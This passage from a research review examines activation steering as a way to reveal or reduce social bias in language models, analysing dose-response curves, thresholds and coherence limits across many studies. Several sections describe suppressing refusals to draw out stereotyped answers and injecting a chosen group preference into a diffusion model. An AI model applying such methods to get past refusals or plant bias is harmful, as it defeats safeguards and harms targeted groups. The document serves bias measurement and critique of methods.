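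Suppose a model is completing "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" and has only three words to choose from. "Soft" has an $M$ of 2, "gentle" has 1 and "determined" has 0. The formula gives these probabilities:

| $\alpha$ | "soft" | "gentle" | "determined" | "soft" or "gentle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% | 57.4% |
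| 3 | 59.8% | 26.8% | 13.3% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

The probability of "gentle" rises and then falls, although the word fits the stereotype. The combined probability of the two stereotyped words follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of the target concept always increases with $\alpha$ in their model, and they describe its curve as S-shaped.

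The example also shows that how the output is measured can distort the curve. If the model always chose its most likely word, it would answer "determined" at $\alpha = 2$ and "soft" at $\alpha = 3$, so the rate of stereotyped answers would jump from 0 to 100% even though nothing had been suppressing the stereotype. An abrupt jump in counted answers is therefore weak evidence that steering has overcome a refusal. Recording probabilities, where the answer format permits it, shows the curve much more clearly.

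The remaining result concerns damage to the model. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in ordinary text. For small $\alpha$, the theory gives

$$\Delta \text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j \,\text{Var}_j(M),$$

where $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs and $\text{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ among the tokens that may follow it. There is no term in $\alpha$ alone because a perfectly trained model is already at its lowest loss, so a small step either way makes little difference. Doubling a small dose quadruples the damage. In the invented example, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the added loss from about 0.0006 to 0.0024, while the gain in stereotyped words only roughly doubles, from 1 percentage point to 2. This is a good argument for testing at low doses, provided that the effect is large enough to measure.

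Real language models also normalise their activations, rescaling them to a standard size before each computation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that with normalisation, a large enough push makes the output independent of the prompt, so the model produces whichever words the vector makes most likely. When they steered towards "evil" at $\alpha = 200$, likely next words included "horrifying" and "murderous". A stereotype direction pushed that far would presumably produce stereotyped words in answer to any question, which would be evidence about the vector but not about a latent bias.

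They tested these predictions on eleven language models, both base and tuned, ranging from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters. The twelve concepts included joy, depression, rudeness and mathematics, but no stereotypes. At each dose, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The resulting curves were mostly S-shaped. The exceptions arose partly because, at some doses, the most likely next token was a punctuation mark, so the output broke down before the concept could dominate it. Loss, measured on a million tokens of web text, rose in every model as the dose moved away from zero in either direction, and levelled off at large doses.

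The evidence for the explanation through $M$ was weaker than the evidence for the shapes. The tokens that dominated at large doses generally had the most extreme values of $M$ only when the steering was at the final layer. Most bias steering happens at the middle layers, where the simple formula is more of an analogy than an exact description.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers rarely report every dose-response curve in full, and usually summarize the curve for each model and attitude by its slope near zero, a threshold dose, or the effect at one fixed dose. Two curves can agree on one of these measures and differ greatly on the others.

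The slope near zero is the rate at which the output begins to change as steering starts. If $f(h)$ is the probability of some answer, Cyberey and colleagues define the slope for a prompt as

$$S = \lim_{\lambda \to 0} \frac{f(h + \lambda v) - f(h)}{\lambda} = \nabla f(h)\cdot v,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient. The slope needs only a tiny push, so the model stays close to its normal state. It also requires no decision about how much bias counts as a lot.

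The slope can badly underestimate the effect of a larger dose. In the example above, the combined probability of "soft" and "gentle" starts at 10% and initially rises by about 10 percentage points per unit of $\alpha$. Extending that line gives 40% at $\alpha = 3$, but the actual probability is 86.7%. A model whose curve is flat near zero and steep later would look unbiased if judged by the slope alone.

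Slopes at doses near zero are also hard to measure from written answers. When Pan and colleagues estimated them from a judge model's scores, the standard deviation across questions was almost twelve times the average slope. They estimated that a straight line is accurate only up to a dose of less than 1% of activation length, far below the doses that visibly changed their models' answers.

Cyberey and colleagues' calculation also differs slightly from their definition. They fit a straight line to the outputs at eleven values of $\lambda$ from −1 to 1, which gives the average slope over that range. This is less noisy but hides any bend in the curve. They start from the neutral point and argue that this recentring changes only the height of the line. That is true if the output changes linearly with $\lambda$, but on an S-shaped curve the slope at the neutral point can differ from the slope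 where the prompt started. Their scores for race and gender in simulated decisions are therefore best understood as average sensitivities.

The threshold dose, where biased output first reaches a level fixed in advance, is close to what people have in mind when they ask how hard they must push to bring bias back. In the example, the stereotyped words reach 50% at $\alpha = 1.8$. Khan and colleagues instead use a fixed rise above the starting level:

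$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha) - B(0) \ge T\},$$

where $B(\alpha)$ is the rate of the behaviour and $T$ is 0.10. With this definition, the threshold in the example falls to 0.7. The choice matters most when models start at different levels. A model that already gives 45% biased answers needs only a slight push to reach 50%, even if steering hardly affects it.

The measured threshold also depends on which doses the researchers try. Khan and colleagues used coefficients of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 87 of the 88 features that reached the threshold did so at 2, 3 or 5, so the measurement did little more than sort them into three groups. The other 12 features had not reached it at 20, so their thresholds are known only to be higher than that. Leaving them out of an average would make the model look easier to steer than it is. In another setting, raising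 $T$ from 0.05 to 0.20 increased the share of features that never reached the threshold from 3% to 30%.

The scoring method can also shift the threshold. Khan and colleagues counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which caught only 57.5% of the refusals identified by an independent judge, so they conclude that their thresholds are probably too high. A keyword search for stereotypes might miss cases in the same way, since text can be insulting about a group without containing any of the listed words.

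The effect at one fixed dose, $B(d) - B(0)$, is the quickest summary to obtain because it needs only two measurements, but it can mislead when used to compare models. Suppose that two models give no biased answers without steering, and that at a dose of 10% one gives 60% biased answers and the other 30%. The effect on the second model is half as large, but this doesn't show how that model would respond to higher doses. It might reach 60% at a dose of 12%, in which case its curve is merely shifted, or it might level off at 30% however high the dose, in which case steering has a weaker effect on it.

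Pinto's measured curves show this problem. He steered six models in ordinary chat and as agents with tools, then divided the effect in the agent setting by the effect in chat. In all five cases he could score, the ratio was above 1 at some doses and below 1 at others. For one version of Qwen 2.5 7B, it went from 10.05 to 0.84. A researcher could therefore have reported that the agent setting amplified steering or weakened it, depending on the dose.

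Two of his cases had almost the same ratio at selected doses, 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.04 for Qwen. Yet to reach half its full effect, Llama needed a higher dose in the agent setting than in chat, while Qwen needed a lower one. Comparing a base model with its tuned version at a single dose could miss the same kind of difference.

Pinto's remedy is to measure enough doses to find the midpoint of each curve, the dose at which the effect is half complete, and then compare midpoints within a model. The raw differences between midpoints still can't be compared across models. In the agent setting, Gemma 3 12B's midpoint fell by 886 units and Qwen's by 12, but in both models the new midpoint was about 62% of the old one. The midpoint is also an imperfect summary, because Pinto found that the curves changed shape as well as position in three of the five cases, and that fitting a different S-shaped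 formula could change the size of a shift up to threefold.

### Crowded directions

Khan and colleagues found that the threshold dose depends partly on how many similar directions surround the one being steered, so even a carefully measured threshold may reflect more than the strength of a disposition. They measured this crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature and its 50 nearest neighbours in the sparse autoencoder. Features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need a smaller dose.

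The suggested explanation is geometric. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.4, a push of 10 along one is also a push of 4 along the other. Neighbours that promote the same behaviour therefore add to the effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the target behaviour as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer.

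The relationship between crowding and threshold is only moderate. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation was −0.546 among 73 features, where −1 would mean that a more crowded feature always had a lower threshold. It was −0.288 at the same layer of the 2B model and about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, there was no relationship among the features that responded. Crowding predicted only the order of the thresholds and explained almost none of the variation in their size. The experiments covered only refusals, so it is not yet known whether the result holds for stereotypes.

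If it does hold, it would weaken comparisons between attitudes. Gender might have a lower threshold dose than caste because the model represents many things that resemble gender, not because it is more prejudiced about women. A matched random direction would not reveal this, since a random direction in thousands of dimensions is unlikely to be close to many of the model's representations. A better control would be a direction that is close to as many representations but unrelated to the attitude.

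Attitude directions can also overlap. Lu and Rimsky's gender and race directions have a cosine of about 0.8, so a push of 10 along gender is also a push of about 8 along race. Pan and colleagues correct for this kind of overlap by combining the directions. If both directions have length 1, adding 27.8 times the gender direction and subtracting 22.2 times the race direction leaves a push of 10 along gender and none along race. But the combined vector has a length of 16.7, so the correction raises the overall dose by two-thirds.

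In the climate experiments with the 3B model, the steered answer gained emphasis on the intended value in 55.2% of comparisons and on the other values in 49.4%, a gap of 5.9 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures. The correction widened the gap to 14.0 points, but it removes only the overlap with directions the researchers thought to include.

### Setting the coherence limit

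Above some dose, a model repeats itself or produces fragments, and this coherence limit is the upper end of any useful dose-response curve. Scoring errors above the limit can look like bias. For example, if a broken model answers "A" to every question and the researchers have balanced the letters properly, it will choose the stereotype half the time. If the threshold is biased output in half of the answers, the model will reach it by breaking down. Errors can also run the other way. At the highest coefficient Khan and colleagues tried, their phrase search agreed with the independent judge only 50% of the time, because it counted repetitive nonsense as an answer without a refusal.

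Raising the dose past the limit can reverse a conclusion. In one of Pinto's models, the effect in the agent setting was almost complete at a dose of 30 but had vanished by 43, after the output became incoherent. The fitted S-curve put the midpoint at 37, which suggested that the agent setting needed 20 units more than chat. Using the dose at which the effect first passed halfway suggested that it needed about 4 units less. Pinto excluded this case, which had been his largest shift toward a higher dose in the agent setting.

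Researchers define the limit on steering strength in several ways. Khan and colleagues discard an answer if it has fewer than five tokens, if it repeats a token more than 15 times in a row, or if the unsteered model assigns the text a very low probability (a perplexity above $e^5$, or about 148). Wang and colleagues adjust the strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and plot results only up to that strength. They also state strength relative to the layer's typical activation length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the largest strength before the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. Researchers would then look within that range for the strongest effect that keeps the increase in loss below a set amount.

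Discarding bad answers without limiting the dose is risky, because the remaining answers may not be typical. At layer 20, Khan and colleagues' filter removed about 24% of the results. In one of Pinto's models, only 8 of 200 items were still usable in both settings at the worst dose. A rate of biased answers based on 8 items is very weak evidence, so the number discarded should appear beside every point on the curve.

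Researchers should set the dose limit before they look at any biased answers. Otherwise they can raise it, perhaps without meaning to, until it includes the dose that gives the result they expected. They could take prompts unrelated to the groups in the test, steer along the attitude direction at increasing doses, and stop when more than, say, 10% of the answers fail a fixed coherence check. The limit would be the last dose that passed. They should also run a few of the real test prompts through the same check with the bias scores hidden, because a model may become incoherent at a lower dose in one answer format than in another.

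Each model and layer needs its own dose limit. If a model reaches its limit before the threshold, the report should say only that the threshold lies above the limit, without estimating its value. A dose below the limit can still damage the model. In the tests by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, loss began to rise as soon as the dose moved away from zero, long before a reader would have noticed any change in the answers.

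## Adding and subtracting stereotype directions

Adding a stereotype direction to a tuned model should bring out bias that the model doesn't normally show, while subtracting it should reduce bias that the model does show. Only adding the direction tests directly for latent bias, and the earliest attempt to do this produced refusals instead of stereotypes.

### Steering Llama 2 towards stereotypes

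Lu and Rimsky ran this first trial on Llama 2 7B Chat, with directions for gender, race and religion. Race had the most examples. For gender, they supplemented StereoSet with their own questions and had GPT-4 generate more in the same style.

They tested the directions on seven unfinished sentences of the form "The woman worked as a", about a woman, a man, a white man, a Black man, a Christian man, a Jewish man and a Muslim man. Without steering, the model completed the two gender sentences in a stereotyped way and refused to complete the five about race and religion. Its gender bias was already visible, so steering could uncover latent bias only for race and religion.

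Lu and Rimsky then added each direction at layer 10 with a coefficient of 2, expecting more biased answers. The model refused all seven sentences, including the two it had completed before, and called them inappropriate or offensive. It still refused at much larger coefficients. It gave biased completions only when they also suppressed refusal, while suppressing refusal alone produced generic answers.

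Steering along a stereotype direction never brought out a stereotype by itself, so the experiment gives no threshold dose for latent racial or religious bias. Lu and Rimsky also don't report the lengths of their vectors or the activations, so we can't convert a coefficient of 2 into a dose and compare it with later work.

The refusals were unexpected because all three stereotype directions had a negative cosine with a direction associated with refusing. Adding a stereotype direction should, if anything, have made refusals less likely. A plausible explanation is that later layers processed the steered activations as they would offensive text, which led the model to refuse. Whatever the cause, the angle between two directions at one layer poorly predicted the effect of steering.

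The completions the model gave once it stopped refusing are weak evidence of hidden prejudice. Lu and Rimsky print only one completion for each sentence and condition, so readers can't tell how often the model would give a similar answer. With the gender direction, both the woman and the man "worked as a doctor", which is less stereotyped than the model's unsteered completions. With the religion direction, the Christian man became a pastor and the Jewish man a rabbi or a priest. Apart from priest, which is wrong, those jobs follow from the religions in the prompts and hardly amount to prejudice.

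When steered with the race direction, the model described both the white man and the Black man as teachers at a local elementary school, then added rambling remarks about racism. This could equally reflect a push towards racism as a topic or a racist view of either man. The race direction also produced the most offensive answer, which made the Muslim man a terrorist. Lu and Rimsky treat this as bias spreading from one subject to another, and suggest that the race direction worked best because it had the most examples. But the direction might equally have made the answers generally hostile to whichever group the sentence named. They did not test a random direction of the same size, which would at least have shown whether any push that large had similar effects.

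Research at the University of Padua has since repeated the design in English and Italian on Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The Italian prompts were machine translations corrected by people. As in the earlier work, the study compared steering alone with steering while refusal was suppressed. Stereotypes appeared in both models and both languages, most clearly for gender and religion. The models sometimes switched from Italian to English when a prompt was sensitive. This makes it harder to compare steering strengths between languages, because a model that changes language partway through an answer may also start to behave differently.

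### Far beyond the normal range

Strong steering can make a tuned model produce hateful text. Anthropic's interpretability researchers found this in May 2024 while using a sparse autoencoder to look for recognisable features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The forum post *extracting interpretable features from claude 3 sonnet* reproduces their account of clamping a feature related to hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation. Claude then alternated between writing racist tirades and expressing disgust at them, calling itself "a deplorable bot" and "clearly biased".

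The account cautions that the model would not necessarily say racist things in normal operation, and compares the intervention to forcing it to do something it had learned to resist strongly. The size of the push is a good reason to accept that caution, because the feature was set to 20 times the highest level that any text in the researchers' sample had produced. Even then, the tuned model's habit of condemning racism was still active while the feature was driving it to write racist text. A simple count of hateful outputs would have missed that condemnation.

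### Choices that refusals hide

Lu and Rimsky's seven sentences did not show how much bias refusals conceal in general. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with 4,800 questions and ten tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each question described a role and asked which of ten groups was most likely to fill it. The roles were positive ("a promotable employee"), negative ("a healthcare scammer") or neutral ("a person who drinks water"). The groups covered 16 categories, such as race, nationality and body type.

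The models refused most of these questions. An answer counted as valid if it named exactly one group. Llama 2 7B Chat gave valid answers to 19.6% of the questions, and Qwen 14B to 12.9%. When Himelstein and colleagues suppressed refusals, the rates rose to 100% and 94.3%. They counted a question as answered if any of several runs gave a valid answer, so the rates for a single run would be lower.

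All ten models departed significantly from an even split in their answers. Llama 3.1 8B chose "Black" for a prisoner likely to reoffend 460% more often than an even split would predict, or about 56% of the time with ten groups to choose from. By the same calculation, it chose "American" as the strongest job candidate about 91% of the time. Qwen 14B picked overweight people for most of the negative roles. Neither newer nor larger models were consistently fairer.

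A model can choose one group more often than others without being prejudiced. If it has to name somebody, it may fall back on a familiar word, and a model that named Americans for every role would get a high bias score without associating them with anything in particular. If a model chooses a group much more often for fraud than for a neutral role such as drinking water, that is better evidence of a stereotype than any uneven split on its own.

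Himelstein and colleagues also tried to show that suppressing refusals doesn't add bias of its own. They ran BBQ on Llama 3.1 8B with and without the intervention, and the bias scores hardly changed. The score for race went from −1.15 to −0.48, and the score for physical appearance went from 15.51 to 15.13. But the rate at which the model declined to answer the ambiguous questions only fell from 73% to 69%. Because the intervention had so little effect in this test, the test can't rule out that it distorts results on questions where nearly all the answers depended on it.

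They also argue that the preferences were visible inside Llama 2 7B Chat even when it was refusing. They fed the unmodified model the answers it had favoured after the intervention and the ones it hadn't, and found that the activations formed separate clusters. This is suggestive, but the two sets of answers also name different groups. If a model usually picks overweight people for negative roles, its "biased" answers will mostly contain the word "overweight", and the clusters may partly reflect that difference in wording.

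The benchmark gives good evidence that refusal rates don't measure fairness. Himelstein and colleagues also claim that tuning suppressed the bias without eliminating it. To support this, they would have to compare the models' answers with those of the base models, but all ten models they tested are tuned. They also don't steer along a stereotype direction, so their results don't show how strong the steering must be for a given stereotype to appear.

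### Injecting a preference

An October 2026 experiment in *Noise Out, Bias In* comes closer to a controlled study of dose. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues steered LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a tuned diffusion language model, to see whether someone who controlled the server could make it favour a chosen group. Most language models write one token at a time, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, revising its guess for each blank until it settles on a token.

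They used 400 BBQ questions in which one of the two people was Black and the text didn't say who the answer was. Each question appeared three times with the options in different positions. The steering direction was the average difference between activations for answers naming the Black person and answers naming the other person, which makes it a group direction. It needn't carry any belief about Black people. They kept this direction the same throughout and varied only the strength:

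| Steering strength | Chose Black person | Chose other person | Declined | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 11.0% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Constant, 3.28 | 22.2% | 18.7% | 38.3% | 20.8% |
| Constant, 4 | 34.8% | 30.3% | 32.6% | 2.3% |
| Constant for each question, averaging 3.28 | 35.2% | 26.8% | 24.5% | 13.4% |
| Adjusted during each answer, averaging 3.28 | 30.4% | 13.8% | 48.1% | 7.8% |

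At a constant strength of 4, the share of answers naming the Black person nearly tripled, but so did the share naming the other person. Steering mainly made the model decline less often. The gap between the two shares, which Hashmi and colleagues count as injected bias, rose only from 1.8 to 4.6 percentage points. A researcher who measured the steering strength needed to reach, say, 30% stereotyped answers would have recorded a low threshold dose for a model that had barely begun to prefer one group.

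The last row comes from a method that measures the probability of the chosen answer after each step, increasing the steering strength if the probability is too low and reducing it as the probability rises. This method produced a gap of 16.7 points. Applying the same average strength as a constant produced a gap of 3.5 points and nearly three times as many invalid answers. Even when each question received its own average strength from the adjusting method, the gap was only 8.4 points. Two experiments can therefore use the same direction and average strength but produce effects that differ several-fold in size.

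Hashmi and colleagues explain this with a simplified account of how the probability $p_t$ of the chosen answer changes from one step to the next:

$$p_t = \gamma\,p_{t-1} + b\,\alpha + d.$$

Here $\gamma$ is how much of the previous probability carries over, $b$ is how sensitive the question is to steering, $\alpha$ is the strength and $d$ is the pull of the model's ordinary answer. With a constant strength, the probability settles at $(b\alpha + d)/(1-\gamma)$. The strength needed to bring it to some level $s$ is therefore

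$$\alpha^* = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,s - d}{b}.$$

This threshold dose applies to a single question and can be low for two different reasons. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the target probability is 0.9. A question with $b = 0.1$ and $d = 0.05$ has a threshold of 4, and without steering the probability of the answer settles at 0.1. Raising $d$ to 0.25 would lower the threshold to 2, and the model would give the answer half the time without steering. Doubling $b$ instead would also lower the threshold to 2, but the model would be no more inclined to give the answer without steering. Only the first case looks like a disposition, and a single threshold for a whole benchmark averages over questions of both kinds. The formula assumes a linear response and applies only until the model settles on its answer.

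Invalid answers deserve almost as much attention as biased ones. Hashmi and colleagues accept an answer only if it begins with one of the option letters, and they include invalid answers in every total. The share of invalid answers did not rise steadily with steering strength. It was 20.8% at the constant strength of 3.28 but only 2.3% at the higher strength of 4. A researcher looking for the coherence limit by raising the strength until the output broke down could have stopped at 3.28 and missed a usable range above it.

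On another benchmark, about social stigmas, the unsteered model gave the stigmatising answer 17.6% of the time and the opposite answer 61.9% of the time, a gap of −44.3 points. One of the comparison methods made every answer invalid. This brought the gap to zero, which counted as a 44.3-point increase in bias, but Hashmi and colleagues report it as a failure. They also scored the benchmark with a second set of rules, which accepted the exact text of an answer but not a repetition of the options. Switching to these rules raised the share of invalid answers from 3.9% to 37.8% at a constant strength of 4, but lowered it from 17.4% to 1.4% for the adjusting method.

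The position of the answers mattered even more. In the main experiment, the adjusting method produced a gap of 39.5 points when the Black person was option A and an average gap of 5.3 points when that person was option B or C. If the experiment had used only one order of options, it could have shown either a large effect or a small one.

The results also varied considerably between groups and models. Hashmi and colleagues don't count the attempts to favour Asian, Latino and white people as successes, because they spoiled too many answers. In LLaDA-MoE, a related diffusion model, steering at a constant strength produced a gap of 25.6 points, slightly better than the 23.3 points from the adjusting method. In a third diffusion model, Dream-7B, the gap reached only 7.5 points.

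The age experiment shows why none of this amounts to finding a latent bias. Without steering, LLaDA chose the younger person slightly more often, by 5.5 points. Steering made it choose the older person more often, by 31.8 points. The simpler explanation is that steering created this preference rather than revealing a hidden one. Nothing in the model's ordinary answers suggests a strong tendency to pick older people.

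### Pushing the other way

Researchers have more often used steering to reduce bias. They either subtract a stereotype direction or add a direction pointing from biased text to unbiased text, which is equivalent. Their results are also evidence about whether such directions influence a model's answers.

In *FairSteer*, Li and colleagues added their correcting vector only when their classifier predicted a biased answer, and they also tried adding it all the time. The scores below are for three of their six models on BBQ, without example answers in the prompt. The bias score is for questions whose text doesn't give the answer, and 0 means no lean either way.

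| Model | Measure | No steering | Always on | Only when flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Accuracy | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| | Bias score | 5.86 | 0.05 | −0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| | Bias score | 13.62 | 0.71 | 1.46 |
| Mistral 7B | Accuracy | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |
| | Bias score | 10.30 | 2.29 | 3.75 |

Leaving the vector on removed nearly all the measured bias from Llama 3 8B but also made the model answer incorrectly more often. Both effects would be expected if the vector mainly pushes the model towards answering "not enough information", which is wrong whenever the text contains the answer. Li and colleagues built the vector by contrasting that option with stereotyped answers.

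CrowS-Pairs, which has no such option, supports the same conclusion. It measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching one, so an even split would score 50. With the full method, Llama 2 13B's score fell only from 70.9 to 69.5, and Mistral 7B's from 71.5 to 71.1. The classifier may have rarely flagged these sentences, in which case the vector was rarely applied. Still, the method added 25 points of accuracy on one benchmark and barely changed the preference for stereotyped sentences, so it probably affected when the model declines to answer more than it affected the model's associations with different groups.

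The BBQ results may also overstate the method's benefit because the test appears to include questions on which the classifier was trained. Li and colleagues used 58,492 BBQ questions to train and validate the classifier, and the benchmark they report on has the same number. The improvement carried over to UNQOVER, a separate set of 40,000 questions, where Llama 3 8B went from 20.8% to 58.0%. But those questions also leave the answer open, so a general push towards declining to answer would help there too.

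*FairSteer* applies its vector at a single strength, so it doesn't show how the effect changes with strength. Siddique and colleagues tried coefficients from −5 to 5 for the average of their nine vectors. As the coefficient rose from 0 to 5, Mistral 7B gained about 16 points on BBQ, but its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 50.1% to 46.0%. BBQ accuracy also rose with the coefficient in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but their MMLU accuracy stayed roughly stable.

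It is less clear that the vectors worked by reducing bias. At its best setting, the averaged vector raised Llama's MMLU accuracy from 52.9% to 58.1%. Reducing prejudice shouldn't help much with MMLU's questions about physics or law, so the vector may also have helped in other ways, such as by making the model better at answering in the required format.

The vectors weren't very specific to their subjects either. On questions that combined race and gender, the race vector raised Llama's accuracy from 80.0% to 84.4%, but the vectors for religion and social class both raised it to 87.5%. Siddique and colleagues interpret results like this as evidence of a general representation of bias, and hope that averaging isolates it. But a general tendency to say "can't answer" would produce the same pattern, and in their example of a success, Llama's answer changed from naming a person to "can't answer".

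### Steering political answers

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, used a similar method to make models' political answers more neutral. They took their prompts from the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement test that places people on an economic and a social axis. They built vectors from pairs of opposing statements in DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B, and used them either one layer at a time or averaged across five layers.

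Steering worked best at a strength of 1.0, where the averaged vector reduced social bias by 50% and the single-layer vectors reduced economic bias by 28%. The effect declined at higher strengths. The averaged vector hardly changed economic bias at any strength.

To score an answer, Nadeem and colleagues counted words from two lists. On the social axis, for example, "equality" and "inclusion" are progressive, and "traditional" and "heritage" are conservative. If $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the two counts, the score is essentially

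$$\text{bias} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n_+ + n_-},$$

and the improvement is the size of this score before steering minus its size afterwards, ignoring the sign in both cases.

This measure creates a peak even if the model's score changes linearly with steering strength. Suppose an answer's score starts at 0.6 and each unit of strength lowers it by 0.6. At a strength of 1 the score is 0, an improvement of 0.6. At a strength of 2 it is −0.6, and the improvement is 0, because the answer now leans just as far the other way. Nadeem and colleagues mention overcorrection and unstable output as possible reasons for the decline. Readers can't distinguish the two from the curve, but they could if the scores were plotted with their signs.

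Word lists are also a crude way to measure opinions. An answer that says "traditional families deserve equality" scores as balanced whatever it goes on to argue. An answer with no listed words scores 0, so steering that made the model vague would look like steering that made it neutral. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that their word lists may miss subtler bias. They also used a classifier to judge the stance of answers in Urdu, where Mistral's economic score went from 2.5 to 0.0 and its social score from 1.23 to 0.5. The classifier is a useful second measure, but it was itself a language model, and no human rated the answers.

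### Removing the group and keeping the insult

Benchmark scores can miss what an intervention has done to the text. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026), in *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, read all 47 of their steered outputs. To get fairer responses to sexist statements from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, they prompted it for a rewrite and steered it from biased sentences towards inclusive ones. Low steering strengths had little effect and high ones produced repetition. They recommend coefficients between 0.6 and 1.2.

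Every output began with "People of all gender identities". Sometimes that was an improvement, but given "Boys are careless", the model wrote that people of all gender identities "lack awareness and responsibility". Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan classed five of the 47 outputs as failures of this kind, in which the model removed the gender but applied the insult to everyone. A measure that compared how the model described men and women would have scored them as complete successes.

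Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) took a more fine-grained approach, using individual features. It followed up work on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge had made the model talk about the bridge, and tested whether turning features up or down could reduce social bias in a similarly direct way. According to the summary *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, the study covered 29 features related to social bias and found that steering one sometimes had unintended effects. The most promising was a feature for neutrality, which reduced bias in nine social dimensions without making the text worse.

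The neutrality result is encouraging for people who want fairer answers, but it is weak evidence about where the bias came from. Making a model more neutral about everything would reduce nine kinds of bias whether or not they had anything in common. Feature labels can also mislead. In the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) test a feature called "gender bias awareness" with the opening "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, Claude gave several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". If turning the feature up changed that mixture, the feature might carry a stereotype about nurses, or it might represent the concept of such stereotypes, as its label suggests.

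### Why subtraction can't reveal a hidden attitude

If subtracting a direction reduces bias, and a push of the same size in other directions doesn't, the direction influences the output. But subtraction reduces bias the model already shows, such as the stereotyped answers Llama 3 8B gave on BBQ before steering. A latent bias would be present on tasks where the model gives no biased answers, so subtraction would have nothing to reduce.

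The size of the reduction also does not show how tuning changed the bias, because steering can give the same result however biased the base model was. Suppose a tuned model gives stereotyped answers to 30% of questions, and subtracting a direction lowers this to 10%. If the base model's rate was 60%, tuning had already removed or suppressed half of the bias, and steering dealt with most of the rest. If it was 30%, tuning had not changed the rate. If it was 10%, tuning had made the bias worse, as Sun and colleagues found when Llama 3 70B had to pair colours with good and bad things.

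Subtraction could reveal more if researchers applied it across tasks. They might build a direction from text that states a stereotype outright, subtract it while the model does a word-association task, and see whether its implicit bias falls. If it did, and the model wasn't just refusing to answer more often, the two tasks would seem to share a representation, even though the model rejects the stereotype when asked. That would be evidence of a link between what the model knows about a stereotype and how it behaves when nobody mentions one. Researchers would still have to run the same subtraction on the base model to find out whether tuning had hidden the link or had never touched it.

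## Steering the model's representation of race and gender

Researchers can also steer along a direction that represents a group rather than a stereotype about it. For example, they might take a loan application that doesn't mention gender, push the activations towards "woman" and then towards "man", and see whether the decision changes. If the direction represents only gender, any change must come from an association already in the model. That would make group directions better evidence of latent bias than stereotype directions, which may introduce the bias they are meant to detect, provided that the group directions really are free of stereotypes and the push keeps the activations within their normal range.

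### An audit within the normal range

The 2026 audit by Cyberey and colleagues took the most care over the size of the push. It covered four simulated decisions:

| Task | What the model saw | Outcome | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Something the defendant said, in African American or standard English | Rates of conviction and death sentences | Race |
| Credit | One of 1,000 German loan applicants' profiles | Probability of answering "bad" risk | Gender |
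| Admissions | First name, grades, clubs and recommendation letters | Probability of answering "yes" | Both |
| Medical exam | A question about a patient | Probability of the correct option | Both |

Cyberey and colleagues measured bias in two ways. First, they changed the prompt, for example by describing the applicant as male or female, and took the difference between the average outcomes. Second, they removed explicit mentions of the group and steered the model along a gender or race direction.

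They steered at eleven strengths, from $\lambda = -1$ (masculine or white) to $\lambda = 1$ (feminine or Black). To set the scale, they took held-out texts that the model had scored for gender or race and compared the spread of the projections with the spread of the scores:

$$k = \left|\frac{\rho^+ - \rho^-}{s^+ - s^-}\right|.$$

Here $\rho^+$ and $s^+$ are the 90th percentiles of the projection and the score among texts on one side of neutral, and $\rho^-$ and $s^-$ are the 10th percentiles among texts on the other side. One unit of $\lambda$ moves the activation $k$ units away from neutral. Suppose the projections run from −6 to 6 and the scores from −0.8 to 0.8. Then $k$ is 12/1.6, or 7.5, and $\lambda = 1$ puts the activation slightly outside the range of the texts. The overshoot would be larger if the model rarely gave a confident answer about a text's group, which is quite possible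 for race, where the texts differ only in dialect. Even then, the change would be much smaller than clamping a feature to 20 times its maximum.

The bias score is the slope of the outcome against $\lambda$. On the credit task, changing "male" to "female" in the prompt lowered the probability that Llama 3.1 8B would answer "bad" by only 0.7 percentage points. Steering gave a slope of −5.1 points, so the model has a bias against men that changing the prompt barely revealed. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the slope is the change per unit of $\lambda$ and the full scale spans two units. If the response is linear, the change across the full scale is about 10 points.

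The largest score came from Saul-7B, a model adapted for legal work. It convicted speakers of African American English about 2.5 to 3 points more often than speakers of standard English, but steering towards the Black end of the race direction gave a slope of about 20 points. The conviction rate rose for both groups. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the features Saul uses to judge guilt overlap with its representation of race.

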